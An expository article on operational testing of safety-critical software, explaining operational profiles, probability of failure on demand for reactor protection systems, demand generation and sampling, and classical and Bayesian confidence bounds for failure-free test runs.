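# Operational profiles and failure-free acceptance testing of safety-critical software

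## Safety systems, demands and the probability of failure

Operational testing is a way of estimating how likely software is to fail in use. Testers first work out the operational profile, which lists the kinds of input the program will receive in service and the probability of each. They then draw inputs at random with those probabilities, run the program on them and count the failures. Where a failure could kill people or release something dangerous, the test is usually stricter, and the program passes only if it handles a set number of random inputs without failing. The method is also commonly called statistical testing, as in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency.

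Nuclear engineers have applied failure-free acceptance testing to the computers that shut down reactors. Such a computer has one simple job, which it rarely has to do but must do correctly on the first attempt.

### A system that waits

A nuclear power station has a protection system that is separate from the equipment that runs the reactor. The protection system only reads its sensors until the plant becomes unsafe, and then it must shut the reactor down. Engineers call this shutdown a trip. In the design that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes, a trip cuts power to the coils that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

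When a pipe carrying cooling water breaks, pressure, temperature and flow start to change. The software reads the sensors repeatedly and must order a trip once a reading crosses its limit. Which limit is crossed first depends on the break. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes this for a boiling-water reactor. When a large pipe ruptures, the water level in the reactor falls while the pressure in the surrounding containment building rises, and either signal may trigger the trip. When a smaller pipe ruptures, the containment pressure reaches its limit first. Two pipe breaks can therefore exercise different parts of the same program.

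A demand is one occasion on which the system must act, including all the inputs it receives on that occasion. For the pipe break, the demand includes the whole history of readings from the start of the accident to the trip, since a single reading would not show whether the pressure was falling or steady. Demands therefore contain many values. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, so one input to it is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. The input also includes anything else that affects the program's behavior, such as values left in memory or the load from other software on the same computer.

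Reactor protection software can fail to trip the reactor when the plant needs it, or it can trip a healthy reactor. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, a study for the NRC, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) measured only missed trips. Here, too, a failure means a failure to act properly on a demand. A late trip also counts, because the output has to be both correct and on time.

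Testing requires an oracle, which is a person, a second program or a simple rule that decides whether each response was correct. The oracle for a reactor protection system can be unusually simple. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) point out in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that every simulated accident in the test should end in a trip, so the oracle only has to check for the trip. Most software has no such simple rule, and real oracles pass some wrong responses and reject some right ones.

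### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. The computerized protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a pfd of 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands, according to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

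A flight-control program reads sensors and moves the control surfaces continuously while the aircraft is in the air, so engineers cannot sensibly count its demands. They instead give it a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Littlewood cites 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for civil aircraft. This figure is not directly comparable with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, because one is per hour and the other is per demand. How often a system with a given pfd fails depends on how often demands arrive. If a plant needs a trip once every two years and the pfd is 10⁻³, a missed trip should occur about once in 2,000 years; with a demand every week, it should occur about once in 19 years.

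Functional-safety standards use the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for functions that act at most once a year, and failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously (*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, 2025). According to the same paper, engineers cannot convert one measure directly into the other for an existing system. Some equipment needs both measures, such as a reactor computer that controls the plant from minute to minute and also protects it.

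The unit used to measure reliability determines what counts as operating experience. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measure the reliability of general software in hours of processor time, because a program that is not running cannot fail. By the same reasoning, if a protection system meets no demand for ten years, those years provide no evidence of how it would respond to one.

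### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

Hardware wears out at unpredictable times, but software does not wear out. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it again whenever exactly the same conditions return, until somebody changes the code. Some engineers therefore object that software does not fail randomly, so a probability of failure on demand (pfd) makes no sense for it.

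A software fault is constant, but the arrival of the input that triggers it is uncertain. Nobody can predict whether the next accident will be a stuck pump or a cracked pipe, how wide the crack will be or how hot the core will be at the time. Each of these details helps determine whether the program mishandles the demand. Littlewood traces the confusion to the phrase "systematic failure", which engineers use for failures caused by design faults. The phrase describes how a fault produces a failure, but the sequence of failures that a plant's operators would see over the years is as uncertain as the sequence of accidents. Chu and colleagues report that a panel of specialists, consulted by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the NRC, considered software failure basically deterministic but still recommended using probabilities because nobody can account for all the variables that cause a failure.

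The input space, the set of all possible demands, gives a more exact picture. The program handles some points in it correctly and fails on the rest. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write the failure probability as a sum. If Q(x) is the probability that a demand drawn from real use is x, then

pfd = sum of Q(x) over every x on which the program fails.

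The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is a probability because the next demand is uncertain. Testers have to estimate its value because they don't know which demands make the program fail. If they did, the programmers would repair the program instead.

Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, examined two Fortran programs that implemented the same reactor-trip function, plotting slices of the input space around known failures. All 30 faults filled connected regions, many of them angular and elongated. Ordinary programming slips would be expected to produce roughly this pattern. For example, if a program should trip the reactor when pressure drops below 150 units but a programmer types 145, it gives the wrong answer only for pressures between the two numbers. The paper acknowledges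 that the programs were simple and that developers had already found many of the faults, so these were probably larger than the faults that survive into service.

The word "fault" is imprecise because two programmers may repair the same failure with different changes, which remove different sets of failing inputs. Frankl and colleagues prefer the term "failure region" for the set of failing inputs that a given change removes. Strigini and Littlewood use the "size" of a fault to mean the probability that a random demand from real use lands in its region. Sizes vary enormously. In data on large IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984 and Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

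### The same program in two plants

The pfd depends on which demands arrive, because the size of each fault does. In an invented example, two plants install identical copies of a protection program. Each plant meets three classes of demand, where a class is a group of similar demands with its own probability. The program has the mistyped pressure limit. In one pipe break out of a hundred, the pressure settles between 145 and 150 and no other reading crosses its limit, so no trip follows. A second, smaller fault makes the program miss one pump breakdown in 10,000. The program handles every control-rod malfunction correctly.

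| Demand class | Chance of failure on a demand of this class | Share of demands at plant A | Share of demands at plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump breakdown | 0.0001 | 90% | 50% |
| Control-rod malfunction | 0 | 8% | 20% |
| Pipe break | 0.01 | 2% | 30% |
| **Pfd of the program** | | **0.00029** | **0.00305** |

The bottom row is a weighted average, found by multiplying each demand class's probability of failure by its share of demands and adding the results. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses this formula for systems that face several classes of demand. For plant A it gives 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00029, or one failure in about 3,400 demands. For plant B it gives 0.50 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.00305, or one in about 330. If the requirement is 10⁻³, plant A meets it comfortably, while plant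 B's probability of failure is about three times the limit, even though both plants run the same code.

Even the pfd for a single class of demands is an average over different events. If plant B's pipes tended to crack slightly rather than rupture, more of its breaks might end in the dangerous band of pressures, and 0.01 would be too low. Chu and colleagues make the same point about real reactors. The protection system receives different patterns of pressure, temperature and water level when a main coolant pipe breaks than when a steam generator tube ruptures, so its failure probability may differ between the two. According to Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, observed reliability depends on the number of faults, their size and location, and the distribution of inputs. Only the input distribution belongs to the plant, and here it changed the pfd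 tenfold, so strictly a program has a pfd only in relation to a particular plant.

### Testing for faults, for coverage and for a probability

Most testing aims to find faults so that programmers can remove them. Frankl and colleagues call this debug testing. The tester guesses where the program is likely to fail and tries inputs there, such as extreme values, unusual combinations, and readings just on either side of a limit. A good tester of the program in the example would try pressures such as 149 and 151 early on and find the mistyped limit within minutes.

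In coverage testing, the tester chooses tests based on the code. The simplest form is to add tests until every statement in the program has run at least once. But a statement can give the right answer on one value and the wrong answer on another. In the example, one demand with the pressure at 100 and one with it at 200 would exercise both outcomes of the comparison, correctly each time, without revealing the fault.

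Neither debug testing nor coverage testing yields a pfd. If a tester hunting for faults tries four pressures near the limit and the program fails on two, the failure rate in the test is 50% for both plant A and plant B, though their pfds differ by a factor of ten. That rate reflects the tester's skill at choosing awkward values. Passing every test doesn't yield a pfd either, because it shows only that the program handled those inputs, and nothing connects them to the share of real demands they represent. Nor does it prove the program free of faults, since testing can do that only by trying every input, as Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*.

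Operational testing draws each test demand with the probability it has in real use. The chance that the system fails on a test demand is therefore its pfd, and the proportion of failures in a large enough sample estimates it. A thousand demands drawn from plant B's profile should produce about three failures. The tester doesn't need to know where the faults are, but does need a good profile, a working oracle and enough independent draws. The tester can also estimate the pfd from a different mix of demands, but only with a further calculation that corrects for the mismatch.

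Operational testing is poor at finding rare faults. A thousand demands from plant A's profile would most likely produce no failure, and both faults would remain. Defenders of operational testing reply that it finds faults in proportion to the harm they do to reliability, whereas a debug tester may remove dozens of Adams's 5,000-year faults and leave the program hardly more reliable. The Cleanroom method of software development dropped debug testing almost entirely, and the testing specialist Boris Beizer attacked it for creating false confidence. Frankl and colleagues mathematically compared how reliable a program is after each kind of testing and the resulting repairs, and found cases that favor each. They conclude that only debug testing has some hope of further improving extremely reliable software, but that it cannot demonstrate the improvement even when it succeeds.

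## Building an operational profile and drawing random demands from it

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the best-known method of building an operational profile. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible and reliability measurements to reflect that realism. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) turned the idea into a procedure that works down through five levels: the customers, which are the organizations that buy the product; the users, who work with it directly; the modes in which the system runs, such as normal service or maintenance; the functions that users need; and the operations, which are the tasks the finished program carries out. At each level, the developers estimate each item's share of total use.

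Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, illustrate a later version of the procedure with Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service sold to telephone companies. Subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network and Fone Follower itself can all start operations. For each of these initiators, the developers list the operations it can start, such as entering forwarding numbers or processing a fax call, and an expert reviews the list. To get the probabilities in the profile, they find out how often each operation occurs and divide its rate by the total rate for all operations.

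The rates can come from system logs, an earlier release, a similar product or the business case that managers prepared before approving the project. If none of these exists, Musa and Williams suggest estimating them, for example by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their figures after seeing one another's. Customers may use the same product in very different ways. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile. This reduced the variety to a set of test environments that a commercial project could build.

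Developers also use a profile to decide where to spend their time. In an example from Musa and Williams, operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to fix ten faults. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, for an average of 5 weighted by use. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Rough probabilities are good enough for this purpose, and Musa argues in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that a profile with errors in its rates is far better than none. An acceptance test for a safety system needs more accurate rates because the probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends directly on them, as the comparison of plants A and B showed.

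A list of operations also does not specify how often each input occurs within an operation. In the Fone Follower test, fax calls made up 17% of use and so received 85 of the 500 test cases. Within the fax operation, according to StickyMinds, testers choose with equal probability among groups of similar inputs, such as forwarding numbers in the local calling area. If 90% of real faxes went to local numbers and the testers had two groups, local and long-distance, only about half of their faxes would be local. The procedure makes sure that testers try both kinds of number, but the failure rate they measure is not the rate that subscribers would experience. Estimating the pfd requires realistic frequencies down to the individual demand.

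### Deciding what one demand contains

Strigini and Littlewood begin with the single test, or test run, which has to be defined to match the requirement. A program that controls a spacecraft during launch must survive the whole launch, so one run is a complete simulated launch. For a telephone switch, one run might be one call, and for a reactor protection system it is one demand. They advise choosing runs long enough that a failure on one does not make a failure on the next more likely, a condition that later calculations depend on.

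The testers then list the inputs. The list in Strigini and Littlewood includes sensor readings, values in memory, the load on the computer, the order and timing of inputs, and how full the disk is. The values in memory can be hard to set up. For example, a telephone switch stores the state of every line and every call in progress, and the easiest way to give it a realistic state may be to run it under load for a while before the test.

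Next, testers decide whether a demand is a single set of values or a trajectory, meaning a sequence of values over time. It has to be a trajectory if successive inputs are correlated, as the readings after a pipe break are. If a tester drew each reading separately, the program might receive pressures of 155, 90 and 140 units in three consecutive cycles. Each value is plausible by itself, but no reactor would produce that sequence. The program might treat the jumps as a sensor fault, and the test would then exercise its fault handling instead of its response to a pipe break. The trajectory also has to run past the latest moment at which a trip would still be in time, or the oracle could not distinguish a late trip from a missing one.

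Input timing matters less for programs that read every sensor on a fixed cycle. The cycle sets the timing of the inputs, and testers can often run the simulated plant faster than real time without changing the program's behavior much. Timing matters more for programs that respond to interrupts, which are signals that make the computer suspend its current task to handle a new event. For these programs, Strigini and Littlewood warn that a randomly generated sequence without accurate timing may be impossible in real use, as well as unrepresentative of it.

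### Why separate distributions are not enough

A program with many inputs has too many possible demands to list a probability for each. If there were few enough to list, testers could probably run them all and would not need statistics. Strigini and Littlewood describe three practical alternatives, which can be combined. Testers can represent the probabilities with a mathematical function, such as a normal distribution for the weight of a part on an assembly line. They can divide the demands into a manageable number of classes and give each class a probability, though this doesn't specify the probabilities of demands within a class. Or they can specify a process that produces demands with the right frequencies, such as a simulator or a set of recordings.

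Each of these has to reproduce the joint distribution of the inputs, which is how often each combination of values occurs. The separate distributions of the variables do not determine it. Strigini and Littlewood show the problem with a program that reads descriptions of hospital patients. If 45% of patients are male and 10% have surnames of more than four letters, it is reasonable to give 4.5% of the test cases to men with such surnames, because sex and surname length are unrelated. But if 10% of patients are pregnant, the same multiplication would make 4.5% of the test cases pregnant men.

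| Patient | Share if sex and pregnancy are drawn separately | Share in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Male, pregnant | 4.5% | 0% |
| Male, not pregnant | 40.5% | 45% |
| Female, pregnant | 5.5% | 10% |
| Female, not pregnant | 49.5% | 45% |

Besides the impossible patients, the separate draws produce only 5.5% pregnant women, a little over half the real share, so the test is less likely to find a fault in how the program handles them. The fix is to draw the sex first and then draw pregnancy with a probability of zero for men and 10/55, or about 18%, for women.

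Most physical inputs depend on one another in this way. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of two thermometers that measure nearly the same temperature, where a tester can generate the second reading by adding a small random error to the first. In another example, the probabilities of three spacecraft commands are 20%, 30% and 50% during ascent and 90%, 5% and 5% in orbit, so the generator has to use the probabilities for the current flight phase when it draws a command.

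### Drawing a reactor accident in two stages

The dependence between inputs gives a natural order for generating a reactor demand. The tester first draws the demand class and then draws the details from the distribution that belongs to that class. In symbols, if Q(x) is the probability of demand x in real use,

Q(x) = sum over all classes c of P(c) × P(x given c),

where P(c) is the probability of the class and P(x given c) is the probability of this particular demand among all demands of the class. Strigini and Littlewood call the distribution within a class a subprofile.

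For example, the engineers at Plant B from the previous section expect 0.25 pump breakdowns, 0.10 control-rod malfunctions and 0.15 pipe breaks a year, or 0.5 demands in total. These figures are again invented, and real pipe breaks are far rarer. Dividing each rate by the total gives shares of 50%, 20% and 30%. A pipe break causes a loss of coolant, and its effect depends on which pipe breaks and how badly, so the subprofile for pipe breaks has to cover both.

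| Where the pipe breaks | Share of pipe breaks | Small crack | Large crack | Complete rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coolant pipe | 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Smaller connected pipe | 90% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

To produce one demand, a computer draws random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the first is 0.83. Numbers up to 0.50 stand for a pump breakdown, those from 0.50 to 0.70 for a control-rod malfunction, and anything higher for a pipe break, so this demand is a pipe break. The second number, 0.64, falls in the upper 90% of the range, which puts the break in a smaller connected pipe. The third, 0.91, falls in the top 20%, which makes it a complete rupture. This combination has probability 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.054, so about 54 of every 1,000 demands should be complete ruptures of connected pipes. The computer draws the location before the size because the chance of a complete rupture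 depends on the location. In this plant, a break in a connected pipe is four times as likely to be a complete rupture as a break in the main pipe.

If the draw had produced a small crack, the testers would still need its exact size, because a slightly wider crack might take the pressure below the band in which the mistyped limit causes a failure. If they used one typical crack to represent all small cracks, the program would pass every small-crack test or fail every one, and neither result would reflect how often it fails on small cracks in the plant. The generator also has to draw the conditions before the accident, such as reactor power and coolant temperature, and draw them jointly where they depend on one another.

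If plant A's pipes failed in the same ways as plant B's, it could reuse the pipe-break table and change only the shares of the classes, but it could not simply borrow plant B's whole profile. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, note that such differences between plants also limit the use of operating experience gathered elsewhere. An average profile for all plants would predict their total number of failures, but Strigini and Littlewood consider it useless for a dangerous plant that needs its own operating license.

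### Plant simulators

The draw gives the tester a break of a certain size in a certain pipe, but the program takes as input pressures, temperatures and flows that change over time. A plant simulator computes these from physical laws. Engineers often have such a simulator already, but it usually contains no randomness, so it produces the same readings whenever it starts from the same break and conditions.

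May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, randomized an existing non-random model of a plant so that it simulated the operational distribution of the protection software's inputs. They stress that it is not enough for the model's readings to be ones the plant could have produced. Twenty textbook accidents would give twenty realistic trajectories, but not in the proportions in which the plant would produce them.

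A simulator handles many joint distributions automatically, since the same equations produce every reading. It also allows tests of a protection system for a plant that does not yet exist. However, it never reproduces the plant exactly. Strigini and Littlewood compare building a simulator to building the software itself, with the same opportunities for misunderstanding. If engineers wrongly believe that pressure always drops quickly after a small break, they may write that belief into both the simulator and the requirements for the protection program. The program would then pass every simulated small break, however many were run, and could still fail in the plant.

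Even a simulator that runs slightly slower than real time can affect the test, because it sends messages further apart than a real plant would. A program that has to choose among several waiting messages will then usually find only one, so the test will rarely exercise the choice.

### Recorded traces and small logs

If a plant is already running, engineers can record its sensor readings and feed them to the new software, or run the new software alongside the old system. They then don't need to describe the operational profile, because the readings are a sample from it. The old system's decisions can serve as the oracle, with engineers investigating each disagreement. Recorded readings are less realistic if the new system would have controlled the plant differently, because the plant would then have produced different readings. This is less of a problem for a protection system, which only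 reads its sensors until it orders a trip.

Demands on protection systems are rare. Strigini and Littlewood describe a plant in which the conditions for a shutdown have occurred ten times since it opened. Ten recordings are far too few for a stringent test, so the testers have to generate demands in some other way. They should usually run the ten recorded demands as well, in case the generator fails to reproduce some feature of the real plant.

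A log of ten demands also gives only a vague idea of the class probabilities. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model programs, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to estimate a range for each class's share from a usage log. The assessor doesn't have to choose a single prior belief about usage, which is hard to defend when the log is short. The assessor fixes only the weight of the prior belief, s, as if there had been s extra demands of unknown class. With M logged demands, of which m belong to the class, the estimated share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). If three of the plant's ten demands were pipe breaks and s is 2, the share of pipe breaks lies between 3/12 and 5/12, or 25% and 42%. If none was a control-rod malfunction, that share lies between 0 and 17%, whereas a tester who relied on the raw count would have left rod malfunctions out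 of the test.

Language models have much longer logs, but their users make far more kinds of request. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists intents, languages, users' expertise and document types among the circumstances whose frequencies a profile would need. Deployment records cover these incompletely because some groups of tasks are sparse, privacy limits personalization, and the feedback that companies record may be selective. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no real usage data, so it simulated a profile from four public benchmarks, weighting each by its number of questions. Those weights need not reflect how often people ask such questions.

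### Usage models

Physical laws are little help in predicting the inputs to a program that people operate step by step. For such programs, *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems* (Poore and Trammell, 1999) describes usage models. A usage model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each possible move from one state to another. For a truck's cruise control, the states might include "off", "on and accelerating" and "on and coasting". The modelers work out the states and possible moves, then assign the probabilities. To generate a test case, a computer starts at the first state and picks each move at random according to these probabilities until it reaches the final state.

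In a Markov chain the next move depends only on the current state, which is often unrealistic. A driver who has the brake pedal fully down at a traffic light will behave differently from one who has it down to avoid a collision. The usual remedy, which Strigini and Littlewood illustrate with this example, is to split the state in two. Each split makes the model larger and reduces its main advantage over a full simulator.

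Poore and Trammell take the probabilities from records of earlier systems or, for a new one, from interviews, user guides and training programs. Without such information, they recommend giving all the moves out of a state equal probability, as the mathematically neutral choice. The result then depends on how the modeler drew the states. If a state has three moves out of it, each gets a probability of one third, but if the modeler splits one of them into two, each of the four gets a quarter, though nothing about the users has changed. Equal probabilities are reasonable at the start of a project, but they are a poor basis for a claim about the pfd.

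Before any test begins, testers can use a usage model to calculate the share of time spent in each state and the average number of steps before a state first occurs. Users can then check the model by judging whether these figures look right. The second figure also shows which states random testing would almost never reach with a practical number of tests.

### Rare classes and stratified sampling

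A random sample can miss rare demands, since chance decides how many demands of each class it contains. At plant B, the probability that a demand comes from a complete rupture of the main coolant pipe is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0015. A test of 2,000 demands contains three such demands on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a test of 1,000 demands the chance is 22%.

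Proportional stratified sampling avoids this. The testers multiply the total number of demands by the probability of each class and draw exactly that many demands at random from the class. A test of 2,000 demands would include exactly three ruptures of the main pipe. Strigini and Littlewood note that this gives a substantial advantage only if the failure probabilities of the classes are very different. Stratification matters most when a small class contains mostly failures, because a sample that missed the class would give a badly misleading result. With 1,000 demands the calculation gives 1.5 ruptures, so the testers have to round, and rounding up to two slightly over-represents the class.

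Stratification guarantees that main-pipe ruptures appear in the test, but three demands provide very little evidence about how the program handles them. A program that failed on a fifth of all such ruptures would handle all three correctly about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Testers can draw more demands from a suspect class and correct for it afterwards. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a class with a probability of 0.01 in which the program fails on one demand in ten. It never fails elsewhere, so its pfd is 0.001. A proportional test of 1,000 demands includes ten from this class and has a 35% chance of showing no failure. If the testers take 100 from the class instead, they will probably see about ten failures. Dividing ten failures by 1,000 tests would give a pfd of 0.01, which is ten times too high. The correct estimate is the failure rate within the class multiplied by the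 real probability of the class: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

To bias the profile toward the demands most likely to fail, testers must know which class of demands is suspect. Strigini and Littlewood warn that many accepted hunches about where software fails have proved misleading, and that a wrong one can do more harm than good. They think it may be best not to bias the profile when developers expect very high reliability and the acceptance test allows no failures. They see good reason to test a class more heavily when its failures would be more serious, and advise setting a stricter requirement for that class, which automatically calls for more tests.

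### Checking the sample against the profile

A generator can have faults, so testers compare the demands it produced with the profile they gave it. The usual method for classes of demand is the chi-squared test. The tester squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers of demands in each class, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. The profile for plant B predicts 500 pump breakdowns, 200 rod malfunctions and 300 pipe breaks in 1,000 random demands. If the sample contains 520, 190 and 290, the sum is 400/500 + 100/200 + 100/300, or about 1.6. With three classes and a correct generator, the sum exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so this sample gives no reason to suspect the generator. A sample of 560, 180 and 260 gives 14.5, and the testers should look for a fault in the generator.

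For a continuous quantity such as crack size, Strigini and Littlewood prefer a test such as Kolmogorov's, which compares the proportion of the sample below each value with the proportion the profile predicts and takes the largest gap. With 300 cracks, a gap of more than about 0.08 would arise by chance only 5% of the time. If the profile puts half of all cracks below a certain size and 60% of the sample lies below it, the gap is at least 0.10 and the generator is suspect. Testers can apply the same check to the simulator's behavior. For example, if they know how far a real spacecraft tends to drift from its intended direction, they can compare that with the drift in the simulator.

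Checking each variable separately can miss errors in how the variables combine. In the hospital example, a sample with 4.5% pregnant men has the right shares of men and of pregnant patients, so only a check on the combinations would expose the error. Even a perfect match shows only that the generator follows the profile the testers wrote down, not that the profile is correct.

### Three sources of error and tests that do not count

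Strigini and Littlewood give three reasons why the demands in a test can differ from real use. The testers may not know the real profile, for example because they overestimate how often pipes break. They may simplify the profile, for example by treating two dependent readings as independent. And they can run only a limited number of demands, so the proportions in the sample differ from the probabilities by chance. More tests reduce these chance differences, and stratified sampling removes them from the proportions of each class. Checks on the sample can catch some of the simplifications. Only better knowledge of the plant can correct a mistaken belief about it. A later section examines how much such a mistake can change the estimated pfd.

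Most projects also run hand-picked tests, because an inspection raised a doubt or a contract requires every part of the code to run at least once. Strigini and Littlewood see good reasons for such tests but exclude them from the count used to estimate reliability, since they don't come from the profile. If the random test of plant B's program consists of 500 demands without a failure, and an engineer adds 500 pipe breaks in which the pressure falls to 100 units, far below the mistyped limit, the program will pass them all. Counting 1,000 successes would make the evidence look twice as strong, though the added tests could not trigger the fault.

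As an exception, they let the assessor include a hand-picked test if it causes a failure. This makes the estimate more pessimistic and offers some protection against small errors in the profile that would otherwise make the estimate too optimistic.

### What a profile costs to build

Musa and Williams estimate that a profile takes roughly half a staff hour per operation. Systems typically have between 20 and several hundred operations, so a profile takes about 10 hours for the smallest and 150 hours for a system with 300. They expect the job to take one or two weeks for a small product, longer for a large one, and less time after the first release. For software reliability engineering as a whole, including the profile, Musa estimates in StickyMinds an operating cost of 0.1% to 3% of the total project cost, plus at most three staff days per person to get started, including a two-day course.

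Musa taught that course and had an interest in making the method seem like little work. The estimates also assume that most of the information already exists in logs and business records, as it often does for a telephone service. They cover listing the operations and finding their rates, but not writing and checking a plant simulator or working out how often pipes of each size crack, which a protection system needs when its plant has recorded only ten demands.

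## What a run of failure-free demands proves

Suppose a protection program handles 4,603 random demands without a failure. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) may still be above zero, since a program that fails once in 10,000 demands could easily pass a test of this length. The testers therefore work out how large the pfd could be before such a run becomes implausible.

### The classical bound

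If the pfd is p, the program handles any one random demand correctly with probability 1 − p. If the outcome of one demand does not affect the next, these probabilities multiply, and the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A program with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ has about a 90% chance of passing 100 demands without failure, a 37% chance of passing 1,000 and a 1% chance of passing 4,603. A larger pfd makes these chances smaller. After 4,603 failure-free demands, either the pfd is below 10⁻³ or an event with at most a 1% chance has occurred.

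To turn this into a rule, the testers choose a small probability α and find the pfd at which the chance of the run equals α. That pfd is the upper confidence bound, and 1 − α is the confidence level. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α for n gives the length of the test:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 99% confidence α is 0.01, and a required pfd of 0.001 gives −4.60517 / −0.0010005 = 4,602.9, or 4,603 whole demands. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give the same figure. They also describe a real reactor protection system with this requirement, for which the utility and the regulator settled on 5,000 demands. A clean run of 5,000 gives 99.3% confidence.

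When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n is approximately −ln α divided by p. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3.0 and −ln 0.01 is about 4.6, the tester needs about 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. Supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. Conversely, 1,000 failure-free demands support a pfd of only about 4.6 × 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lengthens the test by about half, and requiring a pfd ten times smaller makes it ten times longer.

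For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours of operation instead of demands. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is no higher than λ, the software must therefore run for −ln α / λ hours without failure. Littlewood and Wright calculate 4,605 hours for a rate of 10⁻³ per hour at 99% confidence.

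### Which programs pass

The same formula gives the chance that a program with a known pfd passes the test. The table includes the two invented plants from the first section, which run identical code but meet different demands.

| True pfd | Chance of passing 2,995 demands (95% confidence) | Chance of passing 4,603 demands (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.05 × 10⁻³ (plant B) | 0.01% | less than 0.0001% |
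| 10⁻³ | 5% | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 22% | 10% |
| 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ (plant A) | 42% | 26% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 74% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 97% | 96% |

Plant B's program has almost no chance of passing the longer test, as it should. Plant A's program fails it about three times in four, although it is more than three times as reliable as required. A program ten times better than required still fails more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a supplier needs a program with a pfd of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 90 times better than the regulator requires.

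The test therefore rejects bad programs very reliably, but it also rejects many adequate ones. A failure in the test is weak evidence that the program misses the requirement, though the next section covers other reasons to stop when one occurs. Lowering the confidence level to 95% helps plant A's supplier somewhat, but it also makes a program exactly at the limit five times as likely to pass.

### What the 99% refers to

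The 99% confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if testers calculate many bounds this way, at least 99% will lie above the true pfd of the program concerned. Littlewood and Wright stress that in the classical approach the pfd is fixed but unknown, and the bound is the random quantity.

A program that has passed can have much less than a 99% chance of meeting the requirement. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 programs, of which 990 have a pfd just above 10⁻³ and ten never fail. All ten perfect programs pass, and about ten of the 990 pass by luck. About half of the programs that pass therefore miss the requirement, although the test rejected 99% of the unacceptable ones.

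Specialists also describe confidence levels loosely. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains 99% confidence as a better than 99-in-100 chance that the software has the property in question. A classical bound does not justify that reading without some assumption about the programs that come up for testing.

The bound also does not estimate the pfd, because it depends only on the number of demands. Every program that passes gets the same bound of 10⁻³, whether it fails once in 2,000 demands or never.

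### The Bayesian version

In the Bayesian approach, the assessor describes the uncertainty about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived Bayesian formulas for estimating the pfd of programs that had not failed in testing.

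The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To update it, the assessor multiplies the prior by the chance of the observed run, (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The posterior density is

(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that the pfd exceeds some limit p₀ is the area under this curve beyond p₀, which is (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the classical expression with n + 1 in place of n, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra successful demand, and the assessor needs 4,602 successes instead of 4,603.

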